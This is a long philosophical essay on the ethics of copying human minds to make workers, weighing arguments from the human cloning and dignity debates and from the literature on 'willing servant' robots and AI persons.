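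All seventeen members who backed a recommendation wanted a ban on cloning to produce children. Ten of them recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning for research, and seven preferred to let it proceed under regulation, according to the President's Council on Bioethics. The eighteenth member, the law professor Stephen Carter, appears in neither group. Some of the ten, including Meilaender, wanted a permanent ban, but others wanted time to work out regulations, so the vote does not show that all ten opposed creating embryos for use. The psychiatrist Paul McHugh voted with the ten, yet he compared cloning an embryo for research to growing tissue in a laboratory and thought some uses of the resulting cells were legitimate.

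Most of this disagreement was about what an embryo is. In the translator example, the copies are assumed to be persons, so the two sides are much closer. The supporters believe that a being with a child's moral status has a child's protection no matter how or why it was made, so they would have to reject treating the copies as researchers treat embryos. Both sides would presumably condemn deleting the copies after thirty days. They would still disagree about a company that made copies for translation work and then treated them well for as long as they wished to live. The supporters would have no reason to object to the purpose itself, but the opponents would still object that the company had created people as a resource.

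### The 2015 restatement

The New Atlantis' *The Case Against Cloning-to-Produce-Children* (2015) restates the Council's argument and answers its critics. One critic, the law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh, had accused opponents of cloning of an "artifact fallacy", the belief that people born through cloning must be flawed products. She also warned that talk of manufacture would stigmatise them. The journal replies that the objection concerns how cloning brings children into the world, not what the children are, and that any clones who were born would have the same dignity and rights as everyone else.

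That removes the ambiguity in the Council's version, but it also changes the objection. The Council had said that cloning would do the child an injustice. In the restatement, the chief moral problem is the effect on the relationship between generations. Parents who can't control whether they will have a child, or which child, have to hope for one and accept whoever arrives, whereas parents who order a particular genome would learn to expect control. This may be a good reason for a society to forbid cloning, but it gives the clone herself less to complain about.

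Macintosh had also pointed out that identical twins share a genome and still become separate individuals. The New Atlantis answered that twins grow up side by side, while a clone would grow up after an older twin whose life looked like a "genetic prophecy". The philosopher Allen Buchanan had complained that opponents of cloning assume people who want it have unseemly motives, and described a student who would consider it if she wanted a child and had no partner. The journal replied that her wish was itself a cause for concern, because no other technology lets one person have a child without any biological contribution from another.

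John Robertson, another law professor, had argued that cloning can't truly harm a clone, who would otherwise never have existed. This is a version of the non-identity problem. The journal's reply describes a hypothetical scientist who exposes sperm and eggs to radiation and then uses them to create children. Those children would not otherwise have existed either, but surely the scientist is responsible for their diseases and has harmed them. The example is persuasive about disease, but much less so about a healthy clone, who has no comparable injury unless being made to order is itself an injury.

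The journal also defended Kass's claim, in a 1997 essay, that repugnance at cloning might express a wisdom people can't fully put into words. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had objected that people also find colonoscopies disgusting. The journal answered that repugnance involves moral condemnation, which nobody feels towards a colonoscopy. It accepted that the feeling needs reasons behind it, since racists have felt moral repugnance too, and the reasons it gave were about the family.

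### A worker made to order

The Council's list of proposed uses for cloning included producing sets of identical people who might cooperate unusually well in war and peace. The Council did not include this among the purposes it thought worth serious consideration, but mind copying would be well suited to it.

The Council objected that a clone's makers select the whole pattern in advance. This objection fits a copied mind far better, since the translation company orders a worker whose record it has already examined. The company could check each copy's translations against the original's and start again from the scan whenever they were not good enough. The Council feared that parents' attitudes toward clones might lead to "quality control", which would be a normal part of the company's business. The company could also sell the scan to somebody else.

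The claim that makers decide the purpose of what they make applies less well to the translator's copy. Neither a chair nor a newborn clone has plans that could compete with its maker's, but the copy wakes up with plans for the week and aims she formed before the company had heard of her. The company can give her work, but it can't supply her with a purpose as though she had none. It can only push her own purposes aside, which may be a grave wrong but looks more like conscription than manufacture.

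The company also didn't design the mind it copied, which had already formed during the original's life. A printer who makes a thousand copies of a novel hasn't written any of it, and it would be odd for the printer to claim an author's authority over the story. The Council could reply that people who clone a child don't design its genome either, and that it counted them as makers anyway. To be consistent, it would then have to count the company as a maker too. A critic could use the same comparison to argue that neither the company nor the people who clone a child have made a person in a sense that would place them above that person.

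The Council also worried that a clone would grow up in the shadow of a life somebody else had already lived. A copy's trouble would instead be that she remembers that life as her own, but another woman is still living it and 999 others remember it just as well.

The argument about the family hardly transfers to copying minds. Copying an adult mind produces no child, and nobody would copy a translator instead of conceiving a child, so there is no practice of begetting for it to corrupt. It would instead replace hiring, where choosing people for their qualities is proper and nobody expects an employer to accept each applicant as a gift. Workers are protected in hiring because they can turn the job down, ask for more money or leave. A company that can make workers by copying them may no longer have to find anyone who is willing. If copying for labour corrupts a human practice, that practice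 is more likely to be hiring.

The claim that people can suffer an injustice without feeling any harm applies equally to copied minds, since it doesn't depend on genes or parents. If the claim is right, a copy who enjoyed her thirty days could still have a complaint against the company. The most plausible complaint is that the company treats her as property, like the slave owner who keeps the deed. Parents who clone a child may or may not believe that she is theirs to dispose of, but the company acts on that belief when it sets the date of a copy's deletion before she has woken up.

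## The argument that dignity adds nothing to consent and welfare

We can condemn slavery without appealing to dignity. An owner overrides the slave's wishes and usually makes the slave's life much worse, and either fact is enough to make slavery wrong. The British philosopher John Harris similarly thought that anything really wrong with cloning could be explained in terms of people's autonomy and interests. If he was right, the translator's copies can complain about what they never agreed to and about how their lives go, but Kant's rule adds no further complaint.

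### Twins, Lenin and blood donors

Harris first made this case in *Goodbye Dolly?* (1997), which criticised the official reactions to Dolly. He restated it in *Clones, genes, and reproductive autonomy* (2000) and asked whose dignity cloning attacks, and how. If duplicating a genome offends dignity, so do identical twins, who by his figures account for about one pregnancy in 270. The European Parliament had asserted everyone's right to their own genetic identity in March 1997. Harris imagined a life-threatening condition in pregnant women and a cure whose only side effect was to split the embryo in two. He doubted that anyone would withhold the cure to protect that right.

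He also imagined someone cloning Lenin from a cell of the embalmed body in Moscow. The result would not be Lenin, because nobody could recreate pre-revolutionary Russia, his parents, or the hope that Marx's ideas offered at the time. He was answering Axel Kahn, the French geneticist, who had objected that a clone's bodily form and genes would be exactly as other people had decided.

Neither example helps much with mind copying. No two people have ever naturally had the same childhood memories, and a copy of Lenin's living mind would have remembered his parents and his Russia. A sceptic about dignity who wants to defend copying therefore has to rely on Harris's comments on Kant.

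Kahn wrote that an individual should "never be thought of as a means, but always also as an end." Harris replied that this would outlaw blood transfusions. He said the blood in the bottle has less identity than the chicken nuggets on a supermarket shelf. The patient usually neither knows nor cares who gave the blood, so the donor is only a means to the patient.

Kahn answers that Kant forbids only exclusive use, but this doesn't quite deal with Harris's example, which describes exclusive use. It is better to ask how people treat the donor than what the patient is thinking. The blood service asked the donor's permission, checked that giving blood was safe, and would have stopped if the donor had felt faint. Nobody used the donor merely as a means, even if the patient never thought about the donor. But this defence of Kant's rule depends entirely on the donor's consent and health, the two things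 the sceptics care about. Some Kantians would be happy with that. According to Takala and Häyry's *Pure Cloning* (2025), the ethicist Ronald Green read the rule as forbidding us to do to people what they would not rationally consent to.

Harris accepted that Kant's rule forbids treating people "exclusively" as means, but still thought it close to useless in bioethics because people could read it so selectively. If the worry is about embryos, the rule doesn't help settle whether they count as persons, which has to be decided first. If the worry is about the people who grow from them, those people will be as autonomous as anyone else. He granted that the rule excludes slavery, but so do several other principles about autonomy and rights.

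### Why people have children

Harris's other main argument was about motives. People have always had children to get an heir, and some allegedly have them to qualify for public housing. Harris argued that either such parents have other motives too, which satisfies Kant's principle, or the child's autonomy and its interest in being alive matter far more than why its parents wanted it. He added that nobody could ever establish that a parent had only one motive. Harris and Simona Giordano (2003), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning*, wrote that children are always in some sense an instrument, if only of their parents' happiness. They also discussed the case the French ethics committee had pressed hardest, that of parents who want a dead child back. Many couples who lose a baby want another partly to replace it, and Harris and Giordano saw no clear reason to call that unethical.

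This is convincing as a defence of parents, and critics on Germany's ethics council made a similar point. Green relied on the generalisation that parental love almost always prevails. Takala and Häyry point out that parents also die, lose interest or can't cope, which is why even rich countries need child services. But that is true of all parents, not just those who clone.

The argument from mixed motives is weaker for the translation company, which may have no second motive. Its managers may be decent people, but none of them wanted a thousand translators for the translators' own sake, and nobody expects the managers to become attached to them. The argument works better for the widow who has her husband copied, since she wants his company and presumably also wants him to be happy. To defend the company, a sceptic has to fall back on Harris's bolder claim that motives hardly matter so long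 as the new person is free and glad to exist. That claim is vulnerable to the non-identity problem, and Harris himself hedged it by calling motives "either morally irrelevant or subordinate".

An opponent could reply that bad motives reveal a bad character. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* considers this objection to people who would reproduce alone, on the grounds that excessive self-regard makes it harder to relate to others with humility. The article compares the objection to Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes us more likely to treat people badly. In both cases the wrongdoer fails in a duty to himself, and the animal or the child has no claim against him. On this view, a manager who thought of the copies as office equipment would be damaging his own character. That may be true, but if he is about to delete a thousand people, the harm to them is a more obvious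 objection than the harm to his character.

### Organ banks and saviour siblings

In 2006 the journal *EMBO Reports* published an exchange about whether cloning itself uses anybody. In *Thou shalt not clone*, the Berlin bioethicist Christof Tannert (2006) complained that the worldwide prohibition on cloning lacked a firm logical basis and tried to supply one from Kant. He admitted that nobody chooses their own genome and that ordinary parents can be egoistic too. But like the French committee, he valued the genetic lottery, and he pointed out that identical twins also arise by chance. He argued that someone who clones a child deliberately imposes one person's genetic identity on another, which restricts the clone's individuality to satisfy the cloner's wishes. He had no such objection to cloning cells for research, because that produces no person whose autonomy anyone could restrict.

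Pearson (2006), in *Never let me clone?*, agreed that using clones as organ banks would be unacceptable but argued that it was misleading to identify cloning itself as the core problem. A couple could clone a child without taking its kidneys, or conceive one in the ordinary way in order to take them. Pearson also argued that, once people set aside genetic determinism, many of the features that offend them in cloning are present in everyday procreation, where they go unnoticed. Harris had treated the ordinariness of selfish motives as a reason to worry less about cloning, whereas Pearson treated it as a reason to examine ordinary procreation more closely.

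In reply, Tannert (2006) denied in *Clone wars?* that he had relied on genetic determinism. He restated his principle that limiting someone's autonomy is wrong if the limit is arbitrary, avoidable and not necessary for that person's basic needs. Education also limits children's autonomy, but they need it. He argued that cloning does nothing for the clone's well-being, and that a couple's wish for a genetically related child could not outweigh the principle even if they had no other way to have one.

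A limit on autonomy has to leave someone less free than they would otherwise be, and neither Tannert nor the Protocol's drafters showed that chosen genes do this. Every planned birth is also avoidable, if "avoidable" means that nobody had to do it.

Tannert's final test does not depend on copying genes. Some parents conceive a "saviour sibling", a child whose cells can treat a sick relative. Tannert would allow this only if the child was born primarily for its own sake. The company fails this test because it would make no copies without orders for translations.

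Pearson's distinction also applies to the company, though. Copying a translator doesn't oblige anyone to work the copies, confine them or delete them, so a sceptic can say that only those further acts are objectionable. This is right in principle, but the company's plan doesn't separate copying from those acts quite so clearly. Parents who clone a child for a bad reason have years to change their minds, and the child will meet teachers, doctors and perhaps a judge before anything irreversible happens. But the copy wakes up already assigned to the job, on a machine the company controls, with her last day already scheduled.

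### Macklin's challenge

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin extended the complaint from cloning to all of medicine. In a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, she called dignity "a useless concept in medical ethics". She thought people who appeal to it are either restating something more precise or using a slogan in place of an argument. A chapter in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008) summarises her examples. When people talk about the dignity of the dying, they mean that patients should decide about their own life-sustaining treatment. In other contexts, they use the word to mean respect for persons, medical confidentiality, or a ban on discriminatory and abusive practices.

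The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with Macklin in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, an essay in The New Republic. He observed that requiring informed consent already rules out the abuses that gave rise to bioethics, such as Josef Mengele's experiments in Nazi Germany and the Tuskegee study, whose researchers withheld treatment from poor black men with syphilis. If consent is enough to condemn those abuses, it is fair to ask what dignity adds.

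Macklin complained that the 2002 report on cloning by the President's Council on Bioethics never analysed dignity, though the word is in its title. Two years later, *Human Dignity as a Criterion for Science Policy* made the same complaint and added that the report did not address the specific ways cloning might impinge on dignity. That second criticism seems too harsh. Whether or not one accepts the argument, the Council did argue at some length that making a child to a chosen pattern puts the child beneath its maker. But Macklin's charge was accurate. Meilaender, writing in The New Atlantis, allowed that the Council may not always have clarified the term adequately. James Childress told the Council that he thought several critics had overstated their case, and mentioned one who suspected theological concepts behind the word. But he added that leaving dignity unanalysed had invited that kind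 of suspicion.

The Council responded to Macklin by commissioning the 2008 collection, which has 28 essays and commentaries. The opening essay, Schulman's *Bioethics and the Question of Human Dignity*, concedes that people can appeal to dignity to support conflicting answers to the same question. It describes an elderly man with early Alzheimer's disease who wants to stop taking his heart medicine, in the hope of dying before the dementia gets bad. One could say that dignity permits this because he finds the prospect of decline humiliating, that dignity forbids it because all human life has equal dignity, or that dignity requires everyone else to let him decide. Harris had already argued that a ban on cloning may offend dignity. He drew on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that respecting people's dignity means letting them answer the most fundamental questions about their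 own lives, including whether and how to have children.

Schulman also doubted that Kant's version of dignity could help with cloning. If only the rational will gives people dignity, he asked, why should it matter whether they are born of cloned embryos? This is a problem for Kahn and Tannert, who built their objections to cloning on Kant, but it matters much less for mind copying. Kant's idea of dignity may be a good guide to using copies even if it is a poor guide to making clones. A cloned embryo has no will for anybody to override, but the translator's copy has a fully formed one from the moment she wakes, and the company can override it immediately.

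Schulman's best reply to the sceptics is his argument that people who dismiss the religious grounds for human dignity have to show in purely secular terms what it is about human beings that obliges us to respect them. Macklin's "respect for persons" needs that explanation as much as "dignity" does. According to *Defending dignity* (2003), the published responses to her editorial took a similar view, unanimously holding that dignity is somehow the foundation of medical practice and research. Even if this is true, it may not weaken Macklin's argument much, because dignity could be the reason consent matters without ever leading anyone to a verdict that they couldn't have reached by asking about consent and welfare.

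To refute Macklin, a defender of dignity needs a case in which dignity changes the verdict. *Dignity as recognition respect* reports that the philosopher Suzy Killmister defines dignity as the inherent capacity to uphold one's principles. Suppose the company wants one of the copies to translate propaganda for a government she despises. She refuses, the company offers her an extra week of life, and she gives in. She has agreed, and the week may be pleasant, but Killmister can explain that the offer was still vile because it made her betray her principles. Macklin could answer that nobody bargaining for her own life agrees freely. Both answers are plausible and condemn the same offer, so the example doesn't show that dignity is indispensable. It does suggest that "lack of consent" sometimes leaves out part of what a person has suffered.

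Infants may provide a better case for a duty of respect beyond consent and welfare, because a baby can't consent to anything and one who is close to death may have little welfare left to protect. Killmister does not attribute dignity to infants, though she thinks they still deserve moral consideration. *Dignity as recognition respect* argues for extending dignity to people who can't reason or choose, using three gravely ill babies as its examples. But the translator's copies are articulate adults, so an argument that succeeds for babies would not yet show that the copies are owed anything beyond consent and welfare.

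The wider debate hasn't ended in Macklin's favour. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated*, a review of fifteen years of responses, found that some of her critics had attacked claims she never made, while others argued forcefully that dignity has functions beyond respect for persons and their autonomy. Michael Sandel, who supported embryo research on the Council but thinks cloning children is wrong, criticised other opponents of cloning children for accepting the sceptics' vocabulary. In *The Ethical Implications of Human Cloning*, he argued that "the language of rights misses the point". He objected to choosing a child's traits because it reflects parents' ambition to master what they should accept as given, not because it usurps the child's autonomy. If he is right, consent and welfare don't fully capture how parents should receive children, but the translator's copies are not the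 company's children.

### Arguments for the already convinced

Macklin thought that dignity either restates a clearer idea or is a slogan. Dignity could also mean something definite to people who hold certain beliefs and very little to anyone else. Häyry (2003), in *Philosophical Arguments For and Against Human Reproductive Cloning*, found that it often does.

Some people argue that human beings have an essence, which cloning violates. A German parliamentary commission declared in 1987 that human dignity rests essentially on being born and on the natural origins all people share. This claim is specific, but taken literally it would also leave a copied mind with no dignity. Häyry noted that the documents he quoted never explain why cloning attacks dignity and conventional reproduction doesn't, even though people already choose partners and consider family medical histories.

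Another argument starts from a different version of Kant's supreme principle, that we should act only on rules we could will everyone to follow. The objection is that if everyone cloned themselves, the human gene pool would shrink. Häyry replied that a society can let a few infertile people clone themselves without making cloning the only way to have a baby. On a more strictly Kantian version, cloning contradicts itself because it is reproduction that defeats reproduction's natural purpose of combining two genomes. This will convince someone who already believes that reproduction has that purpose. Häyry also found it difficult to see the point of the objection based on the Formula of Humanity, since cloned people would presumably be as free and valuable as anyone else.

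Häyry did not side with Harris, however. Anyone who judges cloning by its outcomes has to decide what counts as harm. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought the law should concern itself only with concrete and fairly immediate harm, and on that view cloning becomes permissible once it is reasonably safe. If grief and anguish count too, a government might have reason to ban cloning for as long as it upsets large numbers of people. Häyry criticised some modern followers of Mill, including Harris, for disregarding distress they consider irrational. Someone who judges by outcomes has to count that distress, unless people's attitudes would be easy to change. Häyry concluded that no philosophical argument on either side could settle the matter for everybody, and that the practical agreement against cloning in 2003 was a "happy constellation" of different reasons that might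 later stop supporting the same conclusion.

Consent and welfare are not neutral standards either. Some people believe that an act can be wrong even if it goes against nobody's will and makes nobody worse off, and Harris gives them no reason to change their minds. But the French committee and the President's Council also cared about consent and harm, though they thought other things mattered too. So if copying a mind turns out to be wrong because it lacks consent or makes people miserable, nearly everyone in this dispute can agree that it is wrong.

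### What the sceptics' rule forbids

Harris and Macklin's views suggest a simple rule for copying minds, though neither was writing about it. Copying a mind is wrong if, and only if, it is done without valid consent from the people whose consent it requires or it produces bad lives. Harris's own conditions for creating a person were that existence should be in that person's best interests and that the person should have the capacity for autonomy "like any other". The second condition seems easy to meet for a cloned baby, who will grow up and leave home, but it is much harder to meet for a company whose workers live on its computers.

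Consent easily explains how the company could have wronged the original translator. It has wronged her if it took the scan during a hospital appointment and never told her, or if she agreed to one copy for a day's trial and it made a thousand.

Now suppose she read the whole contract and signed it. Each copy remembers signing, but it is disputed whether that memory can bind her. If a copy has a valid objection to the work, the company has no right to force her to do it. If she doesn't want to die on the thirtieth day, and nothing she remembers signing can commit her to it, deleting her is killing a person against her will, even if the deletion is painless and 999 very similar people are still running.

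The copies' welfare rules out more. They might spend the month dreading its end, or miss a sister who talks to the original instead. Even an enjoyable month could be a poor life if the company could have let it continue for decades at little cost. Sceptics will disagree about the last case, because a copy who never existed would not have had the month either.

The rule therefore forbids much of what opponents of cloning feared, with no reference to dignity. It forbids breeding people for spare organs and forcing copies to work. It also forbids the company's power to pause or alter a copy at will, at least if the company uses that power without asking her. And it would forbid bereaved parents from making a cloned child's life wretched by punishing it for not being the child they lost.

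A sceptic who judges only by consent and welfare would not condemn parents who clone a child and bring it up well, although the President's Council objected to cloning as a form of manufacture. Nor would the sceptic condemn a manager who privately regards copied minds as company property but always treats them as free people. If the original person agreed, the copies agree, and their lives are good, the sceptic will say that nobody has grounds for complaint.

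The rule is more demanding than it may sound. A company that followed it honestly would have to tell each copy the truth when she woke, let her turn the job down, and keep her running for as long as she wanted to live. It would soon be supporting a thousand people, some of whom would ask for higher wages or tire of translation and want to try something else, and hiring an ordinary translator might cost less.

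## Minds made to want to serve

A company whose copies could refuse work or ask for higher wages might prefer workers who would never think of doing either. A willing servant is a mind made to want to serve and to have no contrary wish. If such a mind agrees to everything and enjoys it, then by the sceptics' rule nobody has grounds for complaint. Philosophers have debated willing servants for about twenty years, usually with robots in mind, and this is the closest existing debate to the one about copying people for use.

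### The Person-o-Matic

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended willing servants against a small literature that unanimously called them slaves. He agreed that enslaving a person is wrong, whether the person's body is flesh or metal. But he took slavery to mean forcing someone to work against their will, and a robot that has always wanted to do laundry isn't doing it against its will.

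The defence requires the maker to create the servant from scratch, because Petersen thought it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires that they would have rejected. The servant must also be free to quit. A laundry robot might reason its way out of loving laundry, much as Gandhi could reason his way out of eating, and forcing it to continue would then be slavery. Petersen doubted that anybody could own such a robot. He suggested that a customer could pay for its creation, as parents pay an obstetrician, without acquiring any rights over it.

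In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, he imagined a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. He went through the buttons in order, arguing that it is hard to find anything wrong with pushing any of these:

1. An ordinary baby, which the machine builds from a couple's genes and grows in an artificial womb. Fertility doctors already do things much like this.
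2. A robot with ordinary human interests. It seems arbitrary to object only to the metal.
3. A person with a taste for healthy food or a passion for mathematics. Many parents work hard to bring up a child like that.
4. A person who likes nothing more than making other people happy.
5. A person who longs to look after your children in particular, or to fold laundry, or to keep the sewers running.

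Anyone who would allow the first button but not the last has to say at which button it becomes wrong to press. The obvious answer is that the later people aren't free, because somebody else chose their desires. Petersen replied with a thought experiment about evolution. Suppose that in hundreds of millions of years natural selection produces people who are born loving to help others. It would be odd to call them less free than we are. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't, freedom depends on how someone came into existence, since the two don't differ in any other way. Petersen found this hard to believe. He pointed out that none of us chose to get hungry, and that a Labrador really does want to fetch even though breeders gave it that desire.

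Petersen also argued, in reply to Kantians, that we don't use the laundry-lover merely as a means, because clean laundry is the laundry-lover's own end as well as ours. But a restaurant owner who hypnotised diners into wanting to pay double could say the same about them. Petersen would answer that the diners had other wishes before the hypnosis, whereas the laundry-lover never did. His reply to Kantians therefore depends on the maker starting from scratch, which will be a problem when the servant is a copy of somebody.

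Despite his arguments, Petersen admitted that he sometimes couldn't shake the feeling that there was something "ethically fishy" about making minds that want to serve. He gave the feeling little weight because gut reactions to people unlike ourselves have a bad record.

### The probe that wants to die

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, tried to turn that feeling into an argument. They used the example of a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel, which comes to the table, recommends parts of its body and looks forward to being eaten. The cow is happy and consents, but it has a mind as good as the diners' and behaves as though its life mattered less than their meal. Schwitzgebel and Garza concluded that the cow lacks self-respect and that its makers are to blame. Their Self-Respect Design Policy requires anyone who makes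 an AI with human moral standing to give it a proper sense of its own worth.

Few servants would have to die to feed someone, but Schwitzgebel and Garza gave a further reason that applies to less extreme cases. In their example, Robo-Jeeves is a butler whose every wish derives from his owner's. If the owner changes his mind for no reason, Jeeves's wishes have to change too, but the owner never has to adjust his wishes to match Jeeves's. Schwitzgebel and Garza thought no one with self-respect could leave all the thinking about what to value to another person.

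The hardest case for Schwitzgebel and Garza was Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft. Its first thought on waking is to fly into the Sun, and it spends the three-day journey collecting data with growing joy. It believes it chose this freely. Sun Probe doesn't obviously lack self-respect, since it defers to nobody in particular and a devoted scientist might also think such a mission worth dying for. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore added another principle, that a mind able to reflect on its values should have a real opportunity, over time, to explore and perhaps change them.

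To show why this matters, they imagined Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to robot school and eventually chooses a career in solar science. By the time it dives into the Sun, it may be identical to Sun Probe in everything except its memories. They held that Second Probe's choice is more its own than Sun Probe's, which is almost exactly what Petersen had called hard to believe. Neither side has much argument beyond its own example, but the view that Second Probe's choice is more its own gets some support from how we judge people. Some people reject everything their parents taught them and later come to agree with most of it, and we usually think their beliefs are more their own afterwards.

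Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, considered only what the finished servant is like, regardless of how it came to be that way. He described a man who has cleared up the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s. The man enjoys the work, spends his evenings reading and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. He isn't servile, because the job suits the life he wants. Schwitzgebel thought a robot like him would be fine too, but it would quit if conditions got bad enough, and it wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. A servant who could never stand up for itself would lack self-respect however happy it was. He conceded that a classical utilitarian, who cares only about pleasure and suffering, would probably not be persuaded.

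### Bales and the deferential wife

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagined servants in the most favorable circumstances he could. They are about as intelligent as people, and serving makes them happy. Nobody coerces them or asks them to do anything immoral. They could leave at any time but never will, because all their desires are connected with serving. They were created with these desires, so nobody has brainwashed them. Bales argued that making such a being would still impair its autonomy, meaning its ability to govern itself.

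One of Bales's two arguments concerns what the servant wants. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat, so each of its desires depends on somebody else's. Bales compared it to the deferential wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973, who is utterly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex whenever he is in the mood. Hill objected that she lacks self-respect, and in particular that she doesn't take her own rights seriously. She is also a clearer example than Kant's liar of someone who might be treating *herself* merely as a means.

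Even she has some wishes of her own, Bales added, and the servant has none. He thought this only makes the servant's dependence more complete, though one could reply that it makes the servant better off, since it has no other wishes for its service to frustrate. Bales acknowledged that the argument applies only to minds that want to serve for its own sake. Petersen's laundry-lover, by contrast, wants clean laundry, and would presumably go on wanting it if every human being disappeared.

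Bales's other argument concerns how the servant was created, and it covers the laundry-lover as well. He argued that if people have their desires *because* those desires suit their creator, their autonomy is impaired, whatever the desires are. He used an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student, while Beth takes life more easily and is thriving in her own way. A dean who disapproves has Beth hypnotised into a psychological twin of Ann. The two now differ only in how they came to think as they do, but most people would say that Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't.

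Petersen could accept all of that, since hypnotising Beth is tampering with an existing person, which he had ruled out. The example shows that how someone came to have a desire can matter, but not that being created with it is objectionable. To show that, Bales needed an account of which influences are illegitimate. He preferred the view that an influence is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency. Evolution can't disrespect anyone, and he suspected that even a creator could avoid doing so by choosing a creature's goals for the sake of its flourishing and leaving it plenty of freedom in how to pursue them. But people who direct another mind's whole will at their own convenience are treating it as a tool. Pruss (2026) objected more broadly, arguing that making a person for any purpose of ours treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is that they should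 live freely.

Bales's version is more plausible, partly because it explains why the maker's reasons matter. But as he acknowledged, it rests on theories of autonomy that many philosophers reject. He also worried that independence might matter to human beings for reasons that wouldn't apply to a very different kind of mind, though this worry doesn't arise for a copied human mind.

### Should the law forbid it?

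Bartek Chomanski is also uneasy about willing servants, but for different reasons. According to Bales, Chomanski thinks the deferential wife's autonomy is compromised by her obsessiveness, not her servility. If so, a mathematician who can think about nothing but mathematics has the same problem, and a servant with a moderate liking for service may have no problem. Chomanski faults the servants' makers for displaying the vice of manipulativeness.

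Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argued that the law should nevertheless allow people to create servants who want to serve, except perhaps extremely servile ones. He imagined a couple who have a son only so that he can help on the farm, and who raise him to be obedient, though they would grudgingly let him leave. A neighbour who locked the couple in a barn for this would be going much too far, even though they aren't admirable parents. Chomanski thought the state would also go too far if it punished them, since criminal punishment is a form of violence too.

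In another of Chomanski's examples, a professor wants a talented student to carry on his work. If he talks her into graduate school by keeping quiet about other careers that would suit her, he has behaved badly but not criminally. If he slips a mind-control pill into her water, punishing him seems much more reasonable, because the pill overrides a mind that developed without him. Chomanski argued that people who program a new mind are not like the professor with the pill, because before the programming there are no values to override.

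Unlike the servant, however, the farmer's son has a way out, because he will meet people who live differently and his parents' influence may fade. Chomanski allowed for laws against extreme servility, but he doubted that lawmakers could find the right threshold. Should they ban a butler who would die to spare his owner a 1 percent loss of welfare, but not one who would die to spare him a 50 percent loss? He suggested keeping the law vague and letting different communities interpret it.

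### Willingness that somebody manufactured

A real maker wouldn't have a Person-o-Matic, the imaginary machine that builds people to order. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, a brain emulation that a fictional company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is barely coherent. The engineers put her through millions of subjective years of testing, during which they deceive her about where she is, erase her memories and induce fear or stress whenever she has an unwanted thought. They keep adjusting her until she holds the approved values deeply and those values feel like her own, and then they sell copies of her.

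By that point Emma might sincerely say that she loves filing taxes. Bradley and Saad argued that this wouldn't excuse what the company had done. She couldn't have consented in advance to the process that made her willing, and consent that depends on so much deception is hardly informed. Her willingness wouldn't reliably excuse what came afterwards either, because she ought to have a chance to reconsider her values and might change her mind.

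The argument doesn't refute Petersen, who defended minds that want to serve from the start. But it makes his defence less useful, since nobody knows how to make such a mind without a long period of training. Copying avoids much of that training. A company that scans one good translator can get a competent worker without tormenting anybody for a million years. But the copy also has the translator's own wishes, which the company didn't choose.

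### Faithful copies

A company could deal with those wishes in three ways. It could make a faithful copy, an unaltered duplicate of someone it picked for her skill. It could make a selected copy, also unaltered, of someone it picked for her docility. Or it could make an edited copy by changing the mind after scanning it.

The objection to designed desires is much weaker against a faithful copy, as Habermas's objection to chosen genes was, because the copy's wishes formed during the translator's own life. Many of them have nothing to do with serving anybody. In this respect the copy is much more like Second Probe than Sun Probe.

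The copy's memories of growing up come from a real person's life. She had those arguments with her parents and considered those other careers, and the copy thinks as she does because of it. Someone might object that the copy still only *remembers* growing up, and that false memories of robot school wouldn't turn Sun Probe into Second Probe, but Sun Probe's memories would be invented. Petersen's point about duplicates is strongest for such a copy, because even someone who thinks history matters could accept it when the duplicate shares the original's history.

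This helps the company less than it seems to, because Petersen's defence no longer applies either. He defended servants who get what they want. The translator likes her work, but she also does it to pay the rent, and she has plans for the weekend. Bales explicitly distinguished willing servants from people who work for a wage. Each copy wakes up with a wage-earner's reasons for working but, under the company's plan, has almost no chance to act on them. The cafeteria worker's job made sense as part of a life that also included books and a motorcycle, whereas the copy gets the job without the rest of that life.

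A company that makes faithful copies has therefore made ordinary workers, who may or may not be willing to serve, and it will have to find out whether they agree.

### Selected copies

Suppose the company finds its faithful copies too troublesome. It scans 10,000 translators, runs a trial copy of each for a day, gives them all a tedious and slightly humiliating task, and keeps the scan of whoever complains least, all without altering anyone's desires.

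The company could compare its test to an audition. Auditions explain why an orchestra is full of good players, but the oboist can play because she taught herself. Similarly, the test explains why the company's workforce is docile, but each copy is docile because of events in the original's life.

But Labradors came about through selection too. Breeders bred from dogs that already wanted to fetch, rather than implanting the wish in any particular dog, and Petersen counted this as deliberate design. The company is more like the breeders than like an orchestra, because an orchestra chooses among people who exist anyway, while breeders and the company decide who will exist. The company made these people because they are the kind who don't complain, and if it had wanted stubborn workers, it would have made a thousand stubborn people instead.

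Bales's argument from the manner of creation therefore applies again, though less strongly, because no one shaped these desires to suit the company. But on his account, an influence is illegitimate when it disrespects someone's agency, and a company can show that disrespect in the traits it selects for. Searching 10,000 people for the one least likely to stand up for herself is different from picking the best translator, who happens to be meek.

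The argument from the content of the servant's desires may apply here in full. Suppose the winner is Hill's deferential wife, who is also a translator. Every copy of her will have the same low opinion of her own claims. Bales thought that her attitude was plausibly the result of oppression. If so, the company is profiting from a wrong that other people did to her. Even if her upbringing explains why she lacks self-respect, the company is responsible for creating a thousand more people who lack it.

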